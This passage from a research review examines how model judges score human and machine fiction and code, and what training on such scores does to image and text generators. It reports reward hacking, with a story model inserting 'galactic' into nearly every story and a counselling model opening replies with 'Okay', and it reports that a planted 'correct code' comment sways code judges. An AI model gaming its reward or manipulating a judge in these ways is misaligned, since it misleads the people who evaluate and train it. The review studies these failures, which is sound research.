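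A better model did much better as a judge in *WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2025). Lin and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 score chapters from 4,000 Chinese web novels, each with more than 10,000 readers, on eight qualities such as dialogue and sensory detail. As a check, they also had it score the opening chapters of 25 winners of the Mao Dun Literature Prize, one of China's most prestigious awards for novels. The prize winners scored high in the web-novel distribution.

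Lin and colleagues then gave 24 language models plot summaries of chapters from 100 of the web novels and had them write the chapters. They describe the resulting order as classics first, then web novels, then machine text. But the strongest models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored near the top of the web-novel distribution, above most of the popular human novelists.

The comparison also favoured the models. Their instructions listed the judge's eight criteria, including the number and quality of metaphors and the amount of sensory description, so they could write to meet those criteria, while the novelists had been writing for readers. Nobody asked readers to compare the novels with the machine chapters, so the novels' low rank may or may not match popular taste.

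### When the judge has read the story before

A judge model may also recognize famous fiction and score its reputation. An earlier version of Wang and Zhou's *SAGE*, from May 2026, includes the prompt instructing the judge to rely only on the text and ignore prior knowledge of literature. Such an instruction can't remove a model's knowledge of Kafka.

Wang and Zhou also repeated the test without the stories, giving the judge only each title and author and asking it to score the piece by what critics think of it. The scores averaged 3.74 with the text alone and 3.72 with the title and author. Wang and Zhou take the close match as a sign that the scores are robust. But the scores would also match if the judge recognised each canonical story from its text and scored its reputation both times.

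The machine stories make the match more worrying. They have no critical reputation, and a title is almost no guide to a story's quality. Yet their average scores with and without the text differed by no more than 0.09 points. Wang and Zhou argue that this rules out reputation as an explanation. It could equally mean that the judge gives any unfamiliar story a score of about 2.8. Testing forgotten human stories of similar quality to the canonical ones would help to separate these possibilities. The pulp stories are unsuitable for this test because many are by well-known writers such as H. P. Lovecraft and have been online for years.

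Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, looked directly for signs that a model recognized the texts it was scoring. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 30 passages, ranging from work by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, R1 named the author or work for four of the five literary passages, two of the five pieces of prestigious journalism, and none of the other 20 passages. The four literary passages it named averaged 9.5 out of 10. The fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8.

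One unnamed passage is little evidence, so Moëll wrote five new passages in the styles of the same authors. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations are also worse writing, so the 1.5-point gap reflects both recognition and quality. But the judge gave the Toni Morrison imitation an average of 9.0 and the Kazuo Ishiguro imitation 5.8, a difference that recognition of the originals can't easily explain.

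### Taking a famous passage apart

Moëll tested whether fame alone determined the score by damaging famous passages by Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. If it did, the damage should make little difference, at least while the judge could still recognise the passage. He rewrote each passage in five ways, then once more with all five changes together. The opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, "124 was spiteful", became "124 was mean" with simpler vocabulary and "The house was bad" with all five changes.

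| Change to the passage | Average loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Short, uniform sentences | 1.99 |
| Neutral, generic voice | 2.34 |
| Broken-up sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All five changes | 5.64 |

The judge was evidently responding to more than fame. The losses also differed between writers in ways that make literary sense. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4. Breaking up Fitzgerald's long sentences lowered his score by 6.2 points.

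Memorization could still be part of the explanation. A model that has seen the opening of *Mrs Dalloway* many times may mark a rewritten version down because it differs from the original. Simplifying the vocabulary also changes the remembered text, yet it lowered the score only slightly, which is some evidence against this explanation. Making the same changes to good unpublished prose would be a cleaner test.

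Vocabulary affected the scores least, although the judge often praised precise word choice in its written reasoning. Simpler vocabulary also lowered the scores of a second model, QwQ, by only 0.40 points on average. A judge's stated reasons may therefore have little to do with what changes its scores. Moëll had no human readers rate the altered passages, so it isn't clear whether vocabulary would have mattered more to people.

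### Queneau with and without his name

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) is closer to the kind of work a model judge might be expected to undervalue. Queneau tells the same trivial story 99 times, including as a dream, as a sonnet and in slang. In the story, a man boards a bus, quarrels with another passenger, and later gets advice from a friend about his coat. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation. They gave GPT-4 the plainest version and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction, and used the results for comparison with Queneau's versions.

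In the Princeton experiment, both people and models favoured texts labelled as human. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | 556 people | 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models chose Queneau and GPT-4 equally often, while ordinary readers slightly preferred GPT-4. When Haverals and Martin expanded the test to include machine versions by 14 models, the judges chose the machine text 54.5% of the time. That would rank Queneau below the machine text, but by only about 31 Elo points.

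The judges had to choose the text that better matched a named style, so these numbers don't measure literary merit. A conventional version can match "science fiction" better than a brilliant but odd one. Haverals and Martin also left out the most experimental exercises, which rearrange the text until it is hard to understand. If model judges undervalue radical work, the bias would probably have been clearest in those exercises.

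Results from the science-fiction exercise suggest that the models may prefer the familiar version of a genre, a tendency the average may hide. Queneau's version has a Martian and invented alien words, while GPT-4 mostly turned the bus into a shuttle and the coat into a space jacket. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 trials, and people chose it in 15 of 30. Haverals and Martin picked this exercise to illustrate their argument, so it may not be typical.

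Labels changed the models' standards as well as their choices. With correct labels, they chose GPT-4's science-fiction version only 46% of the time, and some praised the strangeness of Queneau's. In another exercise, which bans the letter "e", Wright's translation obeys the rule and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose the faulty text in 29% of trials with correct labels and in 64% when it was labeled as written by a person. People chose it less often under the false label, in 18% of trials compared with 39% under the correct one, which suggests that many of them checked the letters.

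The labels also give a rough idea of how much recognition could distort a test like *SAGE*. Correct labels raised the models' preference for Queneau from 50.6% to 70.2%. Labels that identified the texts only as the work of a human and of an award-winning AI had a similar effect, so Queneau's fame can't be the main cause. If a model recognises a Kafka story, it also has the information that a person wrote it, and this alone may raise the story's score. By the same reasoning, the even split without labels suggests that the models either didn't recognise Queneau's text or that recognising it had little effect on their choices.

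### A test with unpublished work

The experiments that produced these conflicting results also differed in their conditions. Human fiction did best when it was famous and was compared with old or deliberately mediocre machine text. It did worst when it was amateur or commercial work compared with the output of strong recent models. Queneau's exercises, which are expert work, came out about even when they were presented without labels alongside GPT-4's output. Because the quality of the writing, the strength of the machine text and the chance of recognition all changed together, these experiments can't show how much each one mattered.

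These three studies also can't establish a reversal. The blind readers in Tutone and colleagues' study were given no expert fiction, and Wang and Zhou, who did include expert fiction, had no blind readers. Haverals and Martin had both expert fiction and blind readers, but the readers weren't specialists and weren't judging quality.

In a better test, writers with a record in experimental prose would each contribute two unpublished pieces that have never been online, one experimental and one conventional. Current models would write competing pieces from the same briefs and at the same length, and the organisers would give every text the same plain formatting. They would also have to keep the texts away from any service that trains on user submissions, or the test could not be reused.

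At least five editors, critics or writers who know this kind of work would then compare each pair without labels. General readers would compare the same pairs separately. The model judges would see each pair in both orders and would also have to guess the author, to check whether they recognize the text. A few passages of literary-sounding nonsense, newly written in Heilig's manner, would show whether a judge's choices depend on anything beyond surface style.

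Such a test need not be very large. Suppose specialists prefer the human piece in 70% of pairs and a judge prefers it in 50%. With 150 pairs, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 11 points, so the disagreement would be clear. Showing a 10-point difference as clearly would take about 600 pairs, which might be hard to commission.

The conventional pieces matter as much as the experimental ones. If a judge agreed with the specialists about the conventional pieces but ranked the experimental ones too low, its problem would be with unusual writing. A general preference for machine prose would be more likely if it ranked both kinds too low. If it scored the experimental pieces highly but scored the nonsense just as highly, its scores would not show that it could recognize good experimental writing. The specialists might also disagree too much to produce a ranking, as people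 often do about difficult new work. The trained writers who compared imitations of famous authors agreed fairly well, but they had familiar work to compare each passage with.

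## Short expert code under human and model reviewers

Anyone can check code by running it, which isn't possible with fiction. If a model judge rejects a function that passes a sound set of tests, the judge has made a mistake, whatever style it prefers. Testing therefore helps determine whether judges mark down skilled programmers, who may solve in four lines what a model solves in 25.

There is little direct evidence on how human and model reviewers judge short expert code. One study compares model judges' verdicts on human and generated functions, but it doesn't separate short functions from long ones. The other studies use altered copies of the same program, pairs of machine-written solutions, or pairs chosen to differ in a quality such as commenting or readability. None reports whether experts who don't know the source prefer concise human code to wordier machine code, so they can't establish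 that preference rankings reverse expert judgment.

### Working functions that judges rejected

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used 184 Java and 190 Python problems, each with a description, a human-written solution and a set of tests. Eight language models wrote their own solutions and then judged whether each function, human-written or generated, was correct. When judging, they saw the description and the function but not the tests.

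For each judge, Crupi and colleagues took the verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), subtracted the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and averaged the differences. A positive number means the judge was too generous. These are the Java results for the five more capable judges, with the range across the eight models that wrote code:

| Judge | Generated functions | Human functions |
|---|---|---|
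| GPT-4 | +0.19 to +0.41 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 to +0.14 | −0.72 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.26 to +0.43 | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.24 to +0.36 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 34B | +0.37 to +0.53 | −0.27 |

The contrast arises partly because Crupi and colleagues dropped every problem whose human solution failed its tests. All the remaining human functions therefore deserve a 1, and no judge can overrate them. Many generated functions failed their tests, so judges could overrate those. GPT-4's −0.47 means that it rejected 47% of the working human functions.

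A fairer comparison uses only functions that work. GPT-4 rejected 28% of all passing Java functions but 47% of the human-written ones, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the passing generated ones. The paper's other figures for GPT-4 (it accepted half of the failing functions and overrated generated code by 0.28 on average) imply that it rejected about 19% of them. GPT-4 therefore rejected working human functions roughly two and a half times as often as working generated ones.

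Style may not be the cause of this large gap. The generated functions that passed probably came mostly from the easier problems, while the human functions cover all 184. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model, which would fit the preference for familiar text that model judges seem to share. One could test this by comparing verdicts only on problems where both the human and the generated function pass, but one would also have to measure the length of the functions.

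GPT-4 also made many mistakes that had nothing to do with who wrote the code. Crupi and colleagues took functions that it had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they do, such as by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4 then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. In a sample of functions wrongly rejected by all eight judges in the study, a third of the errors were hallucinations, such as complaints about statements that the function didn't contain. These judges are old now, and newer ones may well make fewer such errors.

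### Notes written for colleagues

Crupi and colleagues also studied code summaries, the short comments that explain what a function does. Here people gave the human work low marks. Nine raters with master's degrees in computing scored summaries of long functions from 1 to 5, with three raters for each summary. On the Java functions, the original developers' summaries averaged 2.97 for content, fifth out of six and far below GPT-4's 4.68. They came third for conciseness (4.80) and last for being fluent and understandable (3.71), where every model scored at least 4.40.

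The qualified human raters agreed closely with each other about content, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. They also largely agreed with GPT-4 as a judge, which ranked the developers' summaries last for content, while the raters ranked them second to last. GPT-4's average score for these summaries (3.26) was slightly higher than the raters' average.

The scoring guide may partly explain this. A summary earned a 5 for understandability only if it required no specialist knowledge, and a 3 if it was easy for developers who already knew the system. For content, the ideal summary covered everything a reader could infer from the code. A developer leaving a note for colleagues has little reason to meet either standard. A newcomer to the project would probably still be better off with GPT-4's version.

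### A comment that reads "correct code"

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested what sways a model judge by changing how programs look but not what they do. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner-level contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human solution. They removed the existing comments, made one of six changes and asked the judge whether the program was correct. The table shows how many Python programs two of the judges accepted.

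| Change | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: wrong programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash: wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% | 80% | 37% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92% | 49% | 88% | 48% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 85% | 39% | 81% | 40% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 80% | 29% | 76% | 32% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 61% | 18% | 69% | 24% |
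| Variables renamed with 24 random letters | 87% | 45% | 84% | 48% |
| Unused function added | 78% | 33% | 82% | 43% |

Most of the changes made the judge more lenient or stricter toward correct and wrong programs alike, without making it better at telling them apart.

Adding comments doesn't by itself raise scores. A comment claiming expertise had almost no effect on these two judges, and it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct C++ programs from 65% to 61%. Comments that misdescribed the task lowered scores substantially. But none of the added comments accurately explained the code, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would reward helpful ones.

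The results for variable names are the closest thing here to evidence that judges penalise terse code. Contest programmers often use one-letter names, and both judges were generally more likely to accept a program when long gibberish replaced its original names, although GPT-4o accepted slightly fewer correct Java programs after the change. Moon and colleagues found that the effect began with names of only two characters and grew with length.

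Extra length had no consistent effect. Adding an unused function made GPT-4o reject more correct Python programs but made Gemini more lenient. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding didn't remove the biases.

### Where judges and developers part ways

Judging whether code is correct is different from choosing between two solutions that both work. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences, using about 500 developers' choices from each of three settings. In chat, developers compared two answers to a question. In a code editor, they chose either between two suggestions for completing a file or between two edits that followed their instructions. Models wrote all the options, and 13 model judges then chose between the same pairs.

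The researchers drew up ten criteria for each setting, such as conciseness and error handling, and had GPT-5.1 mark which option in a pair did better on each. They then fitted a formula that predicts choices from these marks by giving each criterion a weight. They fitted it separately for the developers and for each judge, so if explanation affects a judge's choices more than the developers' choices, it gets a higher weight in that judge's formula.

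In chat, several judges gave too much weight to explanation. For GPT-5 the difference was 0.355, so a better explanation raised its odds of choosing an answer about 1.4 times as much as it raised the developers'. The judges gave too little weight to detail specific to the user's problem.

In edits, the model judges tended to undervalue clarity, which the criteria define as including detailed documentation and explicit code. DeepSeek-R1's weight for clarity was 0.534 below the developers', although Skywork Critic overvalued it. Model judges therefore don't always reward documentation more than people do. When a model edits developers' own files, the developers seem to want more documentation than most judges reward.

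None of the 13 judges differed significantly from the developers on conciseness in any of the three settings. In one published example, five of eight judges showed the opposite of a bias against short code, choosing a more minimal completion while the developer chose one that spelled out the starting case.

Individual results like GPT-5's need some caution. Mittal and colleagues list 35 significant differences, but they compared 13 judges on 30 criteria, and about 20 of those 390 comparisons would look significant by chance. Their pooled test is more convincing because it found a shared difference on eight of the 30 criteria, where chance would produce one or two.

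Developers' choices are also hard for anyone to predict. The best judge in each setting matched the developer's choice 56% to 68% of the time, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the options were swapped. In a small check with 30 examples per setting, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 67% to 83% of the time.

### Programmers disagree about comments

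In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found no clear consensus among programmers about comments, which makes it harder to call a judge's preference on them an error. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, readability or efficiency. In the commenting pairs, a small language model had added comments to existing code. Three experts, from a pool of 73, rated each pair on a six-point scale from strong preference for one version to strong preference for the other.

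Experts disagreed more about commenting than about any other quality. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.93 points on average, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if both had chosen points on the scale at random. Knowing one expert's rating would therefore help little in guessing another's, though each expert may have had firm views.

Commenting was also where GPT-5 mini's ratings differed most from the experts', by an average of 2.31 points from their mean. This figure doesn't show whether the model's ratings were higher or lower, and the experts disagreed too much with each other for their mean to be much of a standard.

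The model's choices didn't match its stated preferences either. Mokhova and colleagues asked it to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between the matching pieces of code. The two choices agreed only 25% of the time, while random answers would agree half the time. A judge's stated preferences are evidently a poor predictor of which code it will choose.

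### Why reviewers chose a patch

When reviewers explained their choices, they gave code comments much less weight than whether the code worked. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 79 master's students and 14 professionals pairs of patches for four real security flaws in Java programs. Every patch passed the relevant tests, and the reviewers had to choose one from each pair and explain why.

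Of their 372 explanations, 45% mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the code was to understand. Twenty-nine (8%) mentioned more or better comments, and only five (1%) mentioned having less code. Another 17 praised a patch for a related reason, that it avoided redundant code or unnecessary changes.

Comments looked far more important when the researchers asked about them directly. At the end, 82% of the reviewers agreed that comments had influenced their decisions, and 43% agreed that the number of changed lines had. Perhaps comments help people understand a patch, but people don't remember them as the reason they chose it. Reviewers may also have agreed more readily because the questionnaire mentioned comments.

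The experiment did not test concise expert code. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all eight patches, the shortest of which changed 18 lines, and the two patches in a pair never differed by more than four comments. Reviewers might have given quite different reasons for their judgments of a short fix by an experienced maintainer.

Iannone and colleagues also showed why such a comparison would have to hide who wrote each patch. After each choice, they falsely told the reviewers that a person had written one of the two patches and a model the other. Reviewers switched their choice 17% of the time when told that a model had written the patch they chose, and 6% of the time when told that a person had. The professionals switched equally often in both cases, but they made too few choices to rule out a bias.

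### Two functions that pass the same tests

Extra lines can be useful or pointless, and a score for short code depends on telling them apart. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, observed that patches by AI coding agents are consistently longer than the reference patches for the same problems, even when they pass the tests. They defined several kinds of excess, two of which matter most here:

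- Excessive documentation means comments that the reference patch lacks, such as ones that explain obvious code or record what changed but not why.
- Verbose implementation means the same logic in more code than it needs, for example a loop where a built-in function would do.

They wrote these definitions as instructions for a language model that annotated the patches, and told it to assume the reference was the minimal, optimal solution. That assumption counts against any extra line, even a comment that would help a future maintainer.

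A made-up example shows how much depends on such decisions. This four-line Python function returns the average of a list of numbers, or nothing if the list is empty:

```python
def mean(values):
    if not values:
        return None
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Here is a 25-line version:

```python
def mean(values):
    """
    Calculate the mean of a list of numbers.

    Args:
        values: The list of numbers.

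    Returns:
        The mean, or None if the list is empty.
    """
    # Check whether the list is empty
    if len(values) == 0:
        # There is no mean, so return None
        return None

    # Start the total at zero
    total = 0
    # Go through the numbers one at a time
    for number in values:
        # Add the number to the total
        total = total + number

    # Divide the total by the number of values
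    result = total / len(values)
    return result
```

Both return 5 for the list 2, 4, 9, both return 7 for a list containing only 7, and both return nothing for an empty list. Suppose a judge scores them from 1 to 5 on three criteria and takes a weighted average:

| | Short function | Long function |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation | 2 | 5 |
| Economy | 5 | 1 |
| Total with weights of 50%, 35% and 15% | 3.95 | 4.40 |
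| Total with weights of 50%, 20% and 30% | 4.40 | 3.80 |

The long function scores higher under the first set of weights, and the short one under the second. With correctness fixed at 50%, the short function moves ahead when the weight on explanation falls below about 29%. Correctness contributes the most to each total but doesn't affect the order, because both functions score the same on it.

The scores are also debatable. By Wang and Yang's definitions, most of the long function's comments are excessive and its loop is verbose. A judge who agreed might give it 3 for explanation instead of 5. Its total under the first set of weights would then fall to 3.70, and the short function would win under both sets.

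### What passing a test settles

Tests give a partial check on a preference score. If a judge prefers a function that fails sound tests to one that passes them, the test results are enough to show the error without consulting an expert. In the example, the tests rule out neither function, so they don't determine which should rank higher.

The tests also have to be good. Crupi and colleagues checked their 230 original Java problems and found 20 in which the human solution failed its own tests. In nine others, an empty function passed, and in 17 more, a function that only returned a fixed value such as zero passed.

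Even good tests can miss differences in behaviour. Wang and Yang's team used two language models to compare agents' patches with the reference patches, and both models flagged a difference in behaviour for 57% of the patches that had passed. Some of these may be false positives, and a difference isn't always a fault, since a problem description can allow several reasonable choices. The two averaging functions also behave differently. For ten copies of 0.1 in recent versions of Python, the short one returns 0.1 and the long one returns 0.09999999999999999, because the built-in sum corrects for rounding errors and the loop doesn't. This wouldn't matter in most programs, but a strict enough test would fail the long version.

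Maintainability, meaning how easily people can change the code later, is harder to test than correctness, but it isn't purely a matter of taste. Researchers could give one group of programmers the short version of a program and another group the long version, ask both to add the same feature, and record how long they take and how many bugs they introduce. The results would probably depend on who maintains the code. A student might work faster with the long version's comments, while an experienced programmer might have more lines to read and comments to keep up to date.

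## What training on these scores does to models

A wrong leaderboard rank misleads readers. If a developer also trains on the score behind that rank, the error affects what the next model produces.

### Three routes from score to model

Filtering is the simplest way for a score to affect a new model. A developer scores possible training examples and drops those below a cutoff, as LAION did when it selected pictures for its aesthetic subsets. Suppose the examples are a model's outputs, 20% expert-like and 80% generic, and the scorer rates the generic ones higher. If the cutoff keeps 90% of the generic examples and 45% of the expert-like ones, the expert-like share falls from 20% to 11%.

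In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n outputs for one prompt, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one to show to the user or to train on. If 20% of the model's outputs are expert-like and the scorer always ranks generic work higher, an expert-like output is kept from a set of four only when all four are expert-like. The chance of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, because only the order determines which output is kept, but the scorer's consistency matters a lot. If it favoured the generic output in only 73% of head-to-head comparisons, about 10% of the kept outputs would be expert-like.

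In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so training tries to maximise:

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly it counts. The best possible solution is:

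p*(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here p0(y) is the starting model's probability of producing output y, r(y) is the output's score, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If expert-like outputs score one point lower than generic ones, their share at β = 1 becomes:

(0.2 × e^(−1)) / (0.2 × e^(−1) + 0.8) = 8.4%

It is 3.3% at β = 0.5. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a lower β reduces diversity by letting high-scoring outputs gain even more probability.

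The formula can also make a model almost always produce an output that only a modest majority of people prefer. If the starting model produces two outputs equally often and 70% of people prefer the first, a reward model that learns this correctly scores the first 0.85 points higher. At β = 1, the trained model produces the second output 30% of the time, the same as the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.5 it does so 16% of the time, and at β = 0.1 about 0.02% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general result for two outputs and notes that a model trained this way could use one of two synonyms nearly always, even if people only slightly prefer it.

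Filtering the scorer's training data makes this worse. In the earlier HPSv3 example, the agreement filter turned a 70–30 split into a gap of about 6.1 points. With that gap, the picture the minority preferred would make up only 0.2% of the output even at β = 1.

These figures describe the end point of ideal training, and real runs often stop well before it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising an average score narrows a model's output by itself. Without a penalty, the top-scoring output wins however small its lead. A loss of variety therefore doesn't prove that the scores measure quality poorly.

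### Image generators asked for ugly pictures

Guo and colleagues tested whether generators trained towards popular taste can still make an unattractive picture on request. They gave ten generators the 300 everyday captions and the rewritten versions, which specified qualities such as blur or clashing colours. In the table, HPSv3 rates both sets of pictures against the everyday captions, so a high score in the second column means the pictures came out pretty despite the request. The last column shows how often Qwen3-VL judged that the picture from the rewritten caption fitted that caption better than the everyday picture did.

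| Generator | HPSv3, everyday caption | HPSv3, rewritten caption | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56% |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36% |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | 60% |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 78% |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 72% |
| Playground | 11.3 | 7.1 | 58% |
| SD3.5M | 11.7 | 6.5 | 71% |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 72% |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 69% |
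| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 99% |

DanceFlux, a preference-trained version of Flux Dev, shows the clearest harm. Asking for an unattractive picture lowered Flux Dev's score by 3.2 points but DanceFlux's by only 1.1, and DanceFlux's success rate was 20 points lower than Flux Dev's. Playground also succeeded less often than SDXL, which Guo and colleagues treat as its base model. Playground's score fell by 4.2 points, slightly more than SDXL's 4.0, but its everyday pictures scored much higher to begin with, which left more room for a drop.

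Results for the third pair are more mixed. Training on PickScore raised SD3.5M's score on the rewritten captions by a highly significant 4.1 points, but its success rate fell only from 70.7% to 68.7%, a difference of six prompts out of 300 that isn't significant (p = 0.57). Even a slight move towards the requested style counts as a success, so the PickScore version may have followed the captions about as often but less fully. PickScore was also the preference-trained scorer that best recognised pictures matching unconventional prompts, which may be why training on it did less damage.

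SD3.5M-GenEval comes from the same base model and research project as the PickScore version, but its training rewarded following instructions, and its pictures were about as unpolished as the base model's. Whether reinforcement learning makes pictures prettier therefore depends on the score used in training.

Other results also show the damage is avoidable. Flux Krea and PrefFlux had higher success rates than Flux Dev, even though both were trained on preferences. Guo and colleagues suggest that Krea did well because its makers started from a rawer version of Flux and trained it lightly, or because they aimed for a particular taste instead of an average one. Nano Banana's everyday pictures scored about the same as Flux Dev's, but it followed 99% of the unconventional requests. A generator can evidently produce attractive pictures by default and unattractive ones when asked.

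Guo and colleagues also gave DanceFlux and Krea a suitably ugly picture from Nano Banana to start from, along with the caption. Both models made it less ugly, and the HPSv3 score rose by 2.18 points with Krea and 3.13 with DanceFlux.

In the emotion test, the prompts described a neutral scene and mentioned a facial expression once, and BLIP rated how well each picture showed the emotion. DanceFlux can follow a request for an emotion, but mostly when the emotion is pleasant. It scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.36 for sad, 0.33 for frightened and 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for all four. Nano Banana did better with anger (0.84) than with happiness (0.60).

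Scorers may reward models for removing criticism from pictures. Guo and colleagues asked DanceFlux and Krea for pictures criticising war, pollution and censorship, and judged that DanceFlux removed much of the criticism. The scorer HPSv3 gave DanceFlux's picture the higher score in all 20 pairs on their poster. The loss of criticism is their interpretation, because they decline to measure how critical a picture is and ask readers to look for themselves.

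### When optimisation changes who is in the picture

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, an audit presented at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, Magid, Guo and colleagues found that scorers' biases passed into images of people. They repeatedly adjusted the random noise an image generator starts from, which influences the finished picture, to raise a scorer's rating. They did not retrain any generator.

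Some prompts named a person's race and sex and an everyday activity, such as holding a phone. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Other prompts named only an occupation, and the researchers chose starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and sex. Of the people who had not appeared white at the start, a classifier labelled 89% as white after optimisation for HPS, 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. The great majority of people who had appeared white at the start still did.

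The race classifier was a CLIP model, and HPS is built on CLIP, so some of the shift could reflect the classifier instead of a visible change. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because ImageReward is built on BLIP and had nearly as strong an effect, while optimising for CLIP itself had a weaker one.

Researchers agree less about what the scorers respond to. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) altered attributes such as skin tone by degrees within the same image and found that changes in either direction lowered the score, which suggests that the scorer favours unaltered pixels. This is a good reason to be cautious about scores for edited photographs, but it doesn't explain why Magid and colleagues' optimised images shifted mostly in one direction. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) presents evidence that scorers inherit a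 bias towards attractive faces from human raters. ImageReward showed less of this bias, possibly because its annotators' instructions put the least weight on personal taste.

These results show that a bias in a score can become a bias in pictures even when nobody asks for it. A scorer can also be mild in one respect and harmful in another, since PickScore did little to weaken SD3.5M's prompt following but had the strongest sexualising effect. None of this evidence concerns expert art, and adjusting noise is a gentler intervention than retraining a model.

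### Stories that all turned galactic

Training a language model on a preference score can produce writing that neither experts nor the public asked for. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model for 200 steps to write stories. They used a reward model from *LitBench*, which Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) had trained on tens of thousands of comparisons between Reddit stories. It predicts people's choices 78% of the time.

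The reward model's scores kept rising, but the stories' scores on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the Qwen model's private reasoning that named the Reddit forum behind the prompts grew from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model finds features that raise its score without making its work better. The Reddit voters may well have liked some space stories, but they probably didn't want one in reply to every prompt. A reward model rates each story separately, so its score can't account for how many of the previous stories were also about space.

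Using expert judgements didn't prevent the problem. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to counsel patients, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. Its performance on a counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and it came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay". The researchers then added some 15,000 comparisons to teach the reward model not to reward the habits they had found. The reward model's accuracy barely changed (78.5% to 78.6%), and training the counselling model on it led to the same decline, mostly through new habits.

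Continual correction worked better. Every five steps, another language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and wrote penalties for them. The story model trained this way ended at 60.5 on the benchmark, although its reward-model scores were lower. Baldo and colleagues relied on benchmarks, so blind comparisons by readers are still needed to confirm that the stories were better.

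The harm was milder in other experiments. In *RLMR* (2025), training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a writing reward model alone raised its writing quality from 6.14 to 6.35 but lowered its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.4% to 80.4%. Its accuracy on a harder test with several constraints fell from 74.8% to 68.4%. This resembles DanceFlux's problem, since the output became more appealing but less faithful to the request.

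Training on these scores can also make models write longer replies and praise their own work more. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one that writes a critique comparing two replies before scoring them. The model trained on the ordinary scores wrote replies about 45% longer, with roughly seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. Readers may reward such explanations when they are accurate, but a model can learn to add them to a poor story.

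Training on scores doesn't always make writing worse or more uniform. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) found that training on a model judge's verdicts generally beat training on a conventional reward model, with 92% to 97% of outputs rated excellent on three evaluations. The method in *CreativeInstruct* (2026) made stories more varied and earned the highest writing-quality score in three of the model families tested. Both papers relied largely on automatic or rubric-like ratings, so they are better evidence that variety and high scores can coexist than that experts would admire the stories. The human readers' verdicts on models fine-tuned on famous authors' books are stronger evidence that training can move prose towards expert taste.

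### Where the sameness comes from

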